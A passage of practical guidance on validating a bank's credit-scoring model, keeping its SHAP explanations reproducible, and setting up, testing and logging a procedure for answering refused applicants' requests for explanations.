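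The bank should ideally run the tests on recent applications, since the applicants of three years ago may have been different from today's. But it can't do this for the criterion that failed, because it takes about two years to find out whether the model was wrong about a borrower. That test needs older loans, which the bank must keep out of the training data. Otherwise the new model will have learned their outcomes and will appear to make fewer mistakes than it does.

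Explanations can change even without retraining. The bank's comparison group for SHAP is everyone who applied in the past 12 months, so it changes slightly every month, and an applicant's main reason can change while his score stays the same. The bank should keep the comparison group fixed between reviews and archive it with the model, or the auditor won't be able to reproduce the reasons.

### Answering requests for explanations

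Some applicants will ask for more than the letter contains. The bank needs a procedure for answering them that works even when the developer who understands the model is away. An employee confirms who is asking, retrieves the score and reasons recorded on the day of the decision, and answers from that record, not from the current model. The employee then checks any data the applicant disputes and, if it is wrong, has the score recalculated.

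The bank should test this before it needs it. It could have people send in 20 invented requests about test applications, some by phone and some about a model it no longer uses. At least 19 should get a correct answer within ten working days (an invented target).

For every request, the bank should log the date, the question, the model version, the answer, who gave it and whether anything changed as a result. The log contains personal data, so the bank has to tell people that it keeps their questions, restrict access to them, and delete them after a set period.

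The bank can also use the log to improve the letter. If 30 of 120 requests are about what "short time at your current address" means, the letter needs a clearer phrase. But a month with few requests isn't evidence that everyone understood, because people who misread the letter may see no reason to ask, and others may not know that they can. Once a year, the bank could therefore phone 50 refused applicants who never contacted it and ask those who agree to talk why they think it refused them.
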